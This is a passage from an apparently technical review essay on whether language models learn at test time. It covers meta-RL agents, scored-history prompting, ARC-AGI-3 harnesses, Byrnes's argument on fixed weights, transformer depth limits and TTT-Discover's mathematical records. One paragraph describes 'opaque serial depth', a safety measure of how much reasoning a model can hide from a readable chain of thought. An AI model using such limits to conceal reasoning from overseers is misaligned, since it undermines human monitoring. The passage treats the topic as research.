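Reflections help, and the agents do better without the raw record, but these results don't show that the agents need the reflections' *content*. In the paper's Minesweeper example, the reflection recommends a cell because it isn't next to any revealed cell, then describes the same cell as next to one showing a 2. A reflection that contradicts itself could still help by making the next attempt different. Giving the agent a reflection from another board would test whether the content matters.

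### Learning how an opponent plays

An agent can also learn about an opponent over several attempts, since a move that beats one player may lose to another. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a game with three cards) and single-player tasks. The agent played several games against the same opponent without being told what kind of player the opponent was.

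MAGE uses a different reward from LaMer. Each attempt earns the improvement over the one before:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1}), \qquad R(\tau_0) = 0$$

where $R(\tau_n)$ is the result of attempt $n$. If a loss is worth −10, a draw 0 and a win 10, an agent that loses, draws and then wins earns −10, +10 and +10. These add up to 10, the value of the last game, because the earlier results cancel. An agent can therefore lose early games at no cost if it learns enough to win the final one. (Training discounts later attempts, so the cancellation is only approximate.)

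Opponents also differ in strength, and beating a random player is weak evidence of a good strategy. MAGE therefore compares games only with other games against the same type of opponent. When Yang and colleagues mixed opponent types in these comparisons, success at noughts and crosses fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

These are the shares of tasks solved by the final attempt:

| Method | Kuhn poker | Noughts and crosses | Sokoban | Webshop |
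|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 64.8 | 24.2 | 43.8 | 3.9 |
| GiGPO | 65.6 | 41.4 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| LaMer | 59.4 | 60.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| MAGE | 65.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 100.0 |

All of these scores are multiples of 1/128, so each test probably had 128 games. MAGE's lead over LaMer at noughts and crosses would then be nine games, only slightly more than one standard error. In Kuhn poker, 65.6% is the theoretical maximum against these opponents, and the untrained model was already one game short of it. The Webshop result is much too large to be chance, but the metric again counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. MAGE solved 66.4% of tasks on its first try, and five independent attempts at that rate would solve 99.6% if all the tasks were equally hard.

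In the MAGE experiments, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on Sokoban and Webshop, although it had led GiGPO by 12 and 14 points in its own paper. The MAGE experiments let the model reason at length before acting, and LaMer's did not. This may explain the different results, but LaMer's advantage therefore depends on the set-up.

MAGE's draw rate rose from 81.2% to 100% over successive games against a noughts-and-crosses program stronger than any it faced in training. A draw is the best possible result against perfect play, so this shows that MAGE defended well, not that it found a weakness in its opponent. To test whether MAGE adapts to individual opponents, researchers could swap its record of one opponent for its record of another and check whether its play gets worse.

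### Scores in the prompt

Language models can also use scores to improve their answers without being trained to do so. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put a model's previous answers into its context, each with its score labelled as a reward, and asked for another answer. In one version, they alternately told the model to try something completely different and to aim for a higher reward.

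In the Game of 24, players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of 100 puzzles with ordinary step-by-step prompting. It solved 90% within 50 rounds when its context included its earlier answers and their scores, but 49% when it wrote its answers independently and a checker picked out any correct one. GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself by rating whether each step could still lead to 24, so the improvement came from using its own judgement of earlier attempts rather than outside information.

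Telling the model to explore rather than repeat itself would help even if it ignored the rewards. To test whether the rewards mattered, Song and colleagues kept this instruction but removed the rewards, and the model's best answers were significantly worse. Performance also dropped when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context. These results are much better evidence of learning within the context than either meta-RL paper provides.

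In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 scientific papers from their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. Its reward was ROUGE recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that the answer contains. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, while the model reached 0.59 after 200 rounds when it could see its earlier attempts and their scores. It must have learned something about the hidden text from the scores, but it could also have gained by writing longer abstracts with more technical vocabulary, because recall doesn't penalise extra words.

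The method's advantage was smaller on competition maths. Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% of the 30 AIME problems with scored history and 43.3% when it criticised and revised its own answers, a difference of one problem.

### Heads that respond to reward

Song and colleagues also looked for attention heads in Qwen3-32B that respond to the scores. They took five of the model's earlier answers to each of 100 writing prompts and randomly gave each answer a reward of 1 or 10. For each of 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, they measured the attention to each answer, subtracted the attention that answer received when every reward was 1, and correlated the difference with the reward.

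The correlation was significant for 597 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Among the 597 heads, 249 attended more to answers with high rewards and 348 to answers with low ones. The rewards were random, so the heads were responding to the labels, not to better writing.

The heads may not be responding to the labels as rewards. An answer labelled 10 differs from the baseline prompt and one labelled 1 doesn't, so a head that reacts to any changed or larger number would also show a correlation. Repeating the test with the same numbers presented as page numbers would help separate these possibilities. Song and colleagues also didn't ablate any of the heads, so it is unknown whether the model's improvement depends on them.

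The result also doesn't show that RL created these heads. Qwen3-32B had already been through post-training, and the experiment includes no base model for comparison. Training on prediction alone could have produced the heads, because ordinary text contains many items with scores attached, such as product reviews and exam results, and attending differently to high and low scores would help a model predict such text. Testing whether RL created the heads would require the comparison suggested earlier for induction heads, between a base model, an RL-trained copy and a copy with extra training on prediction.

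### Learning unfamiliar games

The prompts in LaMer and MAGE include the rules of the games, so the agents only have to learn about a particular board or opponent. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, has no instructions, so a player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

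ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and its actions back to the game. The Standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

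The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had traced a similar gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to two settings in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. The model spent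 less effort working out the game again before each move.

The harness comparison is therefore a partial test of erasing a model's history. The weights are the same in both conditions, and the model does much worse when it loses some of what it had worked out. But private reasoning can contain plans as well as discovered rules. A model that loses its plan for a twenty-move route has to work it out again, even if its notes describe the rules perfectly. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation. The 36-point gap at maximum effort thus measures the value of continuous memory, only part of which is learning.

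Astra's efficiency is better evidence that it learns the games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Guessing until something works would take far more actions. With the Standard harness, Astra also wrote notes on game mechanics and multi-step plans in a compact notation it had invented.

Comparisons between models have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase, but the scores don't show which part of training produced it. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real problems.

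### Controls that separate learning from luck

Four controls would make it much clearer whether an agent learns from its earlier attempts:

| Control | What it helps rule out | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or shuffle rewards | The agent improves only because it tries different answers | Song and colleagues removed rewards and set them to zero |
| Erase history | The agent would have succeeded anyway on a fresh attempt | Song and colleagues kept only three attempts; ARC Prize's harnesses retain different amounts |
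| Equal numbers of attempts | One method has more chances to succeed | LaMer, MAGE and the Game of 24 |
| Unfamiliar rules | The agent learned the task in training | ARC-AGI-3; LaMer and MAGE changed tasks or opponents but explained the rules |

Shuffling rewards is a better control than setting them to zero. A row of zeros implies that every answer failed, which could change what the model writes. Shuffling keeps the same rewards but assigns them to different answers. Song and colleagues randomised rewards only in their attention experiment, where they didn't measure whether the answers got worse. Demircan and colleagues measured an effect on behaviour when they gave Llama random rewards, but Llama's task was to predict another agent's moves, not to improve its own.

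Researchers should also report the success rate of each attempt, because the chance of at least one success can rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. LaMer's trials stop at the first success, so only the harder tasks reach later attempts, which makes the raw success rates of those attempts hard to interpret. A cleaner experiment would give one trained agent the same number of attempts at every task, including tasks it has already solved. It would compare how the agent performs with its intact history, with that history erased, and with a history from a different task. If the agent learns from experience, its success rate should rise from attempt to attempt only when it has its intact history.

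## How much can be learned while the weights stay fixed

The agents in the last section got better at a game over a few attempts. Steven Byrnes thinks this kind of improvement can't extend to the learning people do over years, however much context a model has. His argument is partly about how transformers compute and partly about what training can find. Researchers have directly tested very little of it.

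### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's examples of real learning are systems that keep changing their weights, or the brain's equivalent. They include AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2013 deep Q-network (an RL agent that learned Atari games) and a person becoming an expert. These learners gain new ways of thinking about a subject as well as new information, can build on what they have learned, and work out things that nobody has shown them.

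Byrnes argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He thinks people discussing language models too often treat the problem as losing track of information, which makes longer contexts and better notes look like solutions.

Byrnes's main example is a hypothetical transformer that learns to imitate a deep Q-network by predicting its moves as it learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer then plays the game with its weights frozen. The Q-network would keep improving if it continued training, but Byrnes doubts that the transformer would go on to play much better than anything it had seen.

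Byrnes argues that an ideal predictor that searched every possible program would find the Q-network's own program, including its learning rule, and could keep running it. Training a transformer searches only among transformers, so it finds the one that comes closest. That transformer would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its activations. He concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out with software that changes the weights.

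In the comments, Byrnes extends his argument from imitation to meta-learning in general, including RLVR. If the obstacle is that fixed weights can't replace a long series of weight updates, it shouldn't matter whether prediction or reward produced them. But he doesn't claim that language models are unintelligent or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He also accepts that they can imitate a few learning steps in context, as the regression experiments suggest.

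This argument has a gap. Even if a transformer can't reproduce what deep Q-learning does over a million updates, an agent doesn't have to do that to win at Breakout. It might reason its way to a good strategy after watching the ball for a minute. To rule that out, Byrnes needs a separate claim about how well a model can think with ideas that are only in its context.

### Linear algebra from a textbook

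Byrnes thinks a language model can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights, because it saw people use them properly many times in training. In one thought experiment, developers train a model on text that contains no linear algebra and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes expects the model to do badly, and he predicts the same for a textbook of some future science that is wildly different from anything in the training data.

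A model with fixed weights could look up definitions in a linear algebra textbook placed in its context, since attention is good at retrieval, but it would have more difficulty with ideas that depend on each other. The textbook defines an eigenvector using matrices and vectors, explains diagonalisation using eigenvectors, and then uses diagonalisation to solve systems of differential equations. A student who reaches that last chapter no longer has to work out what a matrix is every time. The model would have to reconstruct all of these concepts from its context, or find its earlier work in the KV cache in a form it can use.

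Byrnes also imagines Grog, a man from 30,000 BC with a database of 1,000 textbooks, who has to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog finds a safety limit for pulsed lasers but doesn't know what a laser, a pulse, or a nanosecond is. Each answer he looks up raises more questions, and he would need years of study to understand them.

One commenter objected that a searchable database helps a model much less than a text it has read from start to finish. In the commenter's experience, Claude learned a book-length text about as well as a person when it read the whole text in order, but was far less competent when it could only consult it. This is an anecdote, but it does show that Grog's failure with a database isn't evidence about how well a model learns from a textbook in its context.

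Many jobs may not need any of this. Suppose a model with a context of a million tokens keeps half of it free for the current task and writes 10,000 tokens of notes on its work each day. The notes would take 50 days to fill the other half, and by then its developer might have released a better model that could compress them. A model would learn how a particular company works from such notes, but they wouldn't help it much to found a new science, which is the case Byrnes has in mind.

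### Depth within a forward pass

One commenter thought that Byrnes should have based his case on the transformer's architecture instead of on imitation. Let $h_t^\ell$ be the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_t^\ell = f_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_t^{\ell-1}\big)$$

so each vector depends only on vectors from the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones. Information can move forwards through the text and upwards through the layers, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. In a model with $D$ layers, no chain of dependent steps can therefore be longer than about $D$, even if the text has a million tokens.

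Learning by gradient descent is a chain of this kind, because each update starts from the weights produced by the last one. The commenter concluded that one forward pass can imitate at most on the order of $D$ such updates, however the model was trained. Temporal-difference learning shows the same limit. In the construction described earlier, information about a reward moves back one room per layer, so an 80-layer model using this method couldn't move it back more than 80 rooms in one pass.

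Depth limits the number of sequential steps, but some long calculations can be rearranged to need fewer of them. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds if the additions in each round happen at the same time. Depth rules out a learning procedure only if no such shortcut exists.

Safety researchers also study this limit because it affects how much hidden reasoning a model can do. *Opaque serial depth* explains a measure of the same name, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed in 2026. It is the length of the longest computation a network can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written chain of thought. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, it is about $L$. If attention could also pass results along within a layer, it would be about $L + T$ for a text of $T$ tokens.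 Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* mentions transformers that can carry a hidden state through their whole context window. The limit therefore comes from the standard design, which developers can change.

### What written tokens add

Even a standard transformer can get around the limit on sequential steps by generating tokens. Each token is sampled from the last layer's output at one position and becomes the input to the first layer at the next. Generating $T$ tokens with $D$ layers therefore allows about $T \times D$ sequential steps. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, that is a million steps, compared with 100 for reading a text of any length.

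The route back to the first layer is very narrow, though. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each sampled token can carry at most

$$\log_2 131{,}072 = 17 \text{ bits}$$

Models often store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a token can hold about one weight. If the transformer were imitating a network of a million weights, it would need around 940,000 tokens each time it wrote them all out.

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* compares a written chain of thought to a row of copies of the same person. Each copy hears what the previous one said, thinks for about a second, and repeats it with one more word added. The comparison fits the narrow route back to the first layer, which carries one word at a time, but it leaves out the KV cache. A vector that the model computes in layer 40 stays in the cache, and later tokens can read it in full from layer 41 onward. Each copy can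 therefore also see the unfinished thoughts of earlier copies, once its own thinking has got at least as far.

The cache can also do some of the work of changing weights. This is easiest to see in linear attention. For a query $q$, with keys $k_s$ and values $v_s$ from earlier positions, the head's output is

$$\sum_s v_s\,(k_s \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_s v_s k_s^\top\Big)\, q$$

The brackets on the right contain a matrix built entirely from the context. The head multiplies the query by this matrix, just as an ordinary layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Each new token adds a term to the matrix. The cache that supplies these terms grows large in a long context. If an 80-layer model stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, its cache holds about 16 billion numbers after 100,000 tokens.

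One reply to Byrnes is that sampled tokens provide the depth, the cache changes with experience, as weights do during training, and RL can favour a model whose circuits use both to learn. The cache's 16 billion numbers carry less information than their count suggests, because the text and the fixed weights determine all of them, so each token still adds at most 17 bits. Beyond the text itself, the cache holds conclusions the model has already worked out. But a conclusion from layer 90 can affect a calculation in layer 5 only after the model has written it out as tokens.

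How much this matters depends on how easily the lesson can be put into words. "Dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the bricks" takes about a dozen tokens and improves a Breakout player's game a lot, but the timing needed to hit a fast ball might be very hard to describe. Algorithms also differ in how much would have to be written down, which is only a few running totals for UCB but all the network's weights for Q-learning with a large network.

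### Whether training could find such a learner

Byrnes says that replacing one forward pass with 10,000 and a chain of thought doesn't change his argument. When a commenter suggested a recurrent network with a very large hidden state, he agreed that a billion numbers of state could in principle imitate the billion weights of another learner. But he strongly believes that training would never find such a solution in practice, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the original learner. He points out that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms make only about 100 bits' worth of choices, far less information than the code of a real learning algorithm contains.

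Writing removes the depth limit, so Byrnes's case depends instead on a prediction about training, and the evidence from small models is mixed. Wang, Blaser and colleagues found temporal-difference learning in a network's weights that nobody had put there, and gradient descent needs far fewer trials than a blind search would. A commenter on Byrnes's argument trained a small recurrent network to imitate UCB for 50 steps and reported that it kept learning until step 100. However, both rules can be written in a line or two, and neither network had to learn anything that built on earlier discoveries.

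Reinforcement learning would be a slow way to find a more powerful learner, because a model that has to study for a million tokens before the studying helps produces a million tokens for each reward. Another commenter plausibly expects the pressure to learn within a single attempt to increase as developers train on longer tasks. But that pressure only helps if the model sometimes learns well enough to succeed.

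The depth of one forward pass and the 17 bits per token are mathematical facts about a given model, but the rest of this dispute needs experiments. They would have to test whether tokens can carry useful knowledge, whether RL finds a way to use them, and whether a model can think with concepts it has only read about in its context.

People also disagree about what counts as learning. A commenter pointed out that language models can now do programming tasks that take people eight hours, including the time to understand unfamiliar code, and that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule this out. Byrnes answered that this isn't learning for a model that has read billions of lines of code, because it only has to combine things it already knows. He may be right, but then success at ordinary tasks can't count as evidence against his view. A fair test needs material whose main ideas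 are certainly missing from the training data.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

A theorem from Google Research might seem to settle the matter in favour of learning in context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a context on a transformer block is the same as the effect of a change to the block's weights. The proof is short. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the MLP, let $a$ be what attention passes to it when the context is missing, and let $a_C$ be what attention passes to it when the context is there. The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that makes up for the missing context:

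$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$$

Many matrices would do. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

For example, suppose $W$ leaves its input unchanged, $a$ is $(1, 0)$ and $a_C$ is $(1, 2)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

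and the changed weights give without the context what the original weights give with it. The change has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. In a block with a residual stream, the equivalent change also includes an added vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to the function vectors of Todd and colleagues. Their calculations for a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression agreed with its real outputs to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the original result to every position in the text and to later blocks, and also tested it on linear regression.

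The model never computes this change to its weights. Dherin and colleagues state that theirs is a different computation with the same output. Calculating $\Delta W$ requires already knowing $a_C$, so the formula doesn't explain how attention found the useful information. The change also differs for every token the model processes, so it isn't something the model has learned and can keep using.

The theorem is also too general to be evidence of learning. It holds for untrained networks with random weights, and for recurrent networks as well as attention. An equivalent weight change exists even when a model completely misunderstands its context. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding tokens one by one gives a series of weight changes that looks like gradient descent, but they note that any series of additive changes can be written in that form. With linear attention and suitable weights,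 the series does become a real step of gradient descent on a regression problem.

Their experiments are more informative about learning than the theorem is. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit weight changes reduced the error much as fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. They also tried to find a single fixed change that would work for every query, by fitting it to the changes for up to 100 sample queries. In a one-layer model, as the number of samples grew, the fixed change came close to matching the effect of the full context on new queries. This could become a way to turn a context into a lasting update, although regression in a one-layer model is much simpler than a language model learning from a textbook in its context.

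The theorem shows that, for any one token, a context can have exactly the same effect as a weight change, so a model's weights being fixed doesn't by itself mean that the model can't learn. The theorem doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, which is about which changes a context can produce. Those are limited to what the model's fixed attention weights can compute from the context, whereas training can change the weights in whatever way fits the data over millions of steps.

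### Models trained on old text

A model trained only on old text suits Byrnes's thought experiment because its weights lack whole fields of knowledge. One such model is talkie-1930, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026 (Willison, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

*Introducing talkie* tests language models trained on old text on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Python appeared in 1991, so a model whose training text predates it has to pick up the language from the prompt, which contains randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model is compared with a twin that has the same architecture but was trained on web text, so any difference between the two must come from the training. The measure is pass@100, which counts even rare successes.

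The report's example of a successful solution shows what learning from the prompt can look like. The prompt includes a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model has to write the decoding function. The old-text model repeated the original line but changed the plus sign to a minus. It must have recognised in some way that decoding reverses encoding, and found the symbol that does this in a language it didn't know. But ciphers are much older than 1931, and the prompt supplied the rest of the line. The model applied an old idea in new notation, which is much easier than learning a new idea.

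TypewriterLM has an even earlier cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained this 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. To check the cutoff, they compared the probabilities that different models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, assigned about the same probability to descriptions of events from every period.

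Such checks matter because later material easily gets into the training data. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and notes, and Luo and colleagues report that talkie correctly names the US president in 1936. They also warn that instruction tuning can bring in modern ideas, since developers usually take the example answers from living people or current models. They therefore built the answers for TypewriterLM from words in the old documents. A study of whether a model can learn quantum mechanics from its context would need the same care, because a few leaked pages could teach the model some of the theory beforehand.

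Luo and colleagues tested what TypewriterLM knows and how it does on standard benchmarks, which doesn't measure whether it can learn later ideas from a prompt. The benchmark scores do suggest that such an experiment would be hard to interpret:

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
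| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

ARC consists of multiple-choice school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text. The old-text models do much worse on both than the smaller Qwen3-4B, partly because they were trained on less text and partly because the questions are modern. If one of them failed to learn a new science from a textbook, it might be too weak to learn anything difficult. TypewriterLM also has a context of only 8,192 tokens. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book, and at that rate TypewriterLM could hold about 19 pages.

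Pre-1931 text isn't suitable for the linear algebra experiment, since mathematicians were already writing about matrices in the 1850s. Someone would have to filter linear algebra out of a modern corpus and train a strong model on what was left. A second model of the same size, trained with the subject left in, would show how well such a model can do the exercises at all. Fine-tuning a copy of the filtered model on the textbooks would show how much it can learn from the same pages through weight updates. Byrnes's claim predicts that the model with the textbooks only in its context would fall further behind as the exercises required more new concepts at once. If it caught up when allowed to write more before answering, that would support the reply that tokens and the cache can substitute for weight updates.

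### Benchmarks of unfamiliar material

Benchmarks can test stronger models on material that their training is unlikely to have covered. Experts created the contexts in *CL-bench* (2026), either inventing the knowledge or taking it from obscure specialist areas. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks in four families: reasoning in a specialised domain, applying a system of rules, carrying out a procedure, and finding regularities in data or simulations. Graders check the answers against about 31,600 criteria in total.

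CL-bench tested whether its tasks depend on the context by removing the context from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and giving them to GPT-5.1, the best model in its original tests. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them. Few studies of learning at test time have such a clean control. The result means that when a model does solve a CL-bench task, it has almost certainly used something in the context that wasn't available from its weights.

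The information the model used may still be quite simple. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) analysed what it calls specification items for these tasks, and traced 95.5% of them to the task or its context. Explicit declarations accounted for 71.6% of the items, and examples that implied the requirement for only 2.0%. So what a model needs is often stated outright, and the model mainly has to notice and apply it. That is difficult in a long document, but it is closer to following unfamiliar instructions than to building up a new set of concepts. The discovery tasks are probably closer to what Byrnes means by learning, so their scores deserve separate attention.

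The same paper tested twelve existing methods for helping models with such tasks and found only limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt. This suggests that the difficulty doesn't come only from how the material is presented, but it doesn't show that fixed weights are the cause. Fine-tuning a model on each context and testing it on the same tasks would help show whether weight updates do better.

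*CLBench-V* (2026) tests some of these abilities separately, in tasks that include charts, maps, scanned pages and other images. At the lowest level, the model has to find evidence in the context. At the next, it has to apply new information. At the highest, which the paper describes as the hardest, it has to learn new knowledge and transfer it to a problem. A model that does well on the lower levels but badly on the highest would fit Byrnes's view that keeping track of information is different from gaining knowledge.

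Neither benchmark is long enough to fully test Byrnes's claim, since he is most confident about learning that takes people years. CL-bench contexts average 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000 at most, or about 24 and 150 pages at 300 pages per 128,000 tokens. Even the longest is shorter than many introductory textbooks. Poor results at this length would be strong evidence for his view, because he expects longer and more interconnected material to be even harder, but good results would still leave open the possibility of a limit at greater lengths.

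## Searching for new solutions to open problems at test time

A model that solves an open problem can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had one. But it can find the answer without learning anything new after training, either through a huge number of tries or by applying a familiar method more carefully than anyone had before.

### Three levels of novelty

A solution can be new in three ways. It is a *personal best* if it beats the model's own earlier attempts. It is a *record* if it beats the best published result or settles an open question. It uses a *new concept* if it depends on an idea absent from the model's training.

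A system can set personal bests without learning anything. If its attempts are independent and no two score the same, the $n$th attempt has a $1/n$ chance of being the best so far. Over 25,600 attempts, the expected number of personal bests is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{25{,}600} \frac{1}{n} \approx 10.7$$

Records are harder to set, but they don't require new concepts either. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) defines a discovery as a solution that scores higher than the best known one, and says that discovery problems by definition require ideas beyond all existing human knowledge. But the formal definition requires only a higher score, which can come from running a known method better or for longer. Byrnes's claim that a model can't think fluently with ideas it has met only in its context is about new concepts. Showing that a solution used one would require knowing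 what was in the training data, and no known study has done this for a record.

### Searching with a frozen model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps its language models' weights fixed and stores experience as a collection of scored programs. It uses rules inspired by evolution to select promising programs from the collection and puts them in a prompt. A model then writes a new program, a checker runs and scores it, and AlphaEvolve adds the program and its score to the collection. Earlier attempts therefore affect the model only as text in the prompt.

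One of its test problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. The problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size so that, when each number in the second set is subtracted from each number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four distinct differences, so none occurs more than once. With {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the difference −2 occurs twice. For large $n$, the smallest possible count for the most common difference is about $cn$, where $c$ is a constant whose exact value is unknown.

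Mathematicians had proved that $c$ lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. A suitable step function (a function whose graph is made of flat pieces) proves an upper bound, and a short program can check it, so every attempt gets a precise score. AlphaEvolve set a record by lowering the upper bound to 0.380924, an improvement of only 0.000003.

### Training on the problem itself

TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues released in January 2026, also keeps a collection of earlier solutions, but it updates the model's weights too, by running RL on the one problem to be solved. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and trained only a small set of added weights. Each run had 50 training steps with 512 attempts per step, or 25,600 attempts in total, and cost about $500.

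Ordinary RL maximises the average reward, which makes sense for a model that people will use repeatedly. Here the researchers need only one excellent solution and can throw the model away afterwards. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]\Big]$$

where $s$ is the solution that an attempt starts from, $a$ is what the model writes, and $R$ is the score. The exponential makes high scores count far more than middling ones, and $\beta$ controls how much more. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the original model, each attempt gets the advantage

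$$A = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\text{mean of } e^{\beta R}} - 1$$

Suppose four attempts from the same starting solution score 0, 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 2. Their advantages are about −0.94, −0.94, −0.54 and +2.41. The score of 1 is above the average of 0.75, so ordinary RL would encourage that attempt, but TTT-Discover discourages it because another attempt did much better. A large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. The method therefore adjusts $\beta$ separately for each starting solution.

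To choose which earlier solution to build on, TTT-Discover gives each one a priority:

$$\text{priority}(s) = Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best score the system has reached by building directly on $s$, or the score of $s$ itself if the system hasn't built on $s$ yet. $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank higher in the collection, $T$ counts all expansions so far, $n(s)$ counts those from $s$ or its descendants, and $c$ is a constant. After 99 expansions, the second term is $10\,cP(s)$ for a solution that the system has never built on and $cP(s)$ for one it has expanded nine times, so the system can still choose a mediocre solution that it has rarely expanded.

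### What TTT-Discover found

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report results for every problem they tried. This selection also shows the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model with frozen weights. An arrow shows whether lower or higher is better.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
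| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul GPU program, microseconds ↓ | 1,371 | None | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder contest 39 ↑ | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The goal in the autocorrelation problems is also to find step functions that prove bounds. TriMul is an operation used in protein-structure prediction, and the task is to make it run fast on a graphics processor. AtCoder holds programming contests. For contest 39, the search started from a program by another AI system that was good enough for fifth place.

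TTT-Discover set records on four of these five problems, by margins of varying size. Its AtCoder score is only 65 points above the best human's, while its TriMul program takes 15% less time than the best human one. Its improvement on the Erdős problem is 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, but the two improvements together removed less than 3% of the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

The frozen model also beat AlphaEvolve on the Erdős problem, making each attempt without access to the others. At least some records of this kind therefore don't require learning at test time.

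The winning programs used familiar methods. For the Erdős problem, the program combined gradient descent with random search. For the first autocorrelation inequality, the model mostly used linear programming, following ideas from the paper that had set the human record. The organisers of the TriMul competition judged that the model's strategy resembled the best human solutions but was better executed. These are good reasons to classify the results as new records that didn't introduce new concepts.

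### Earlier solutions and weight updates

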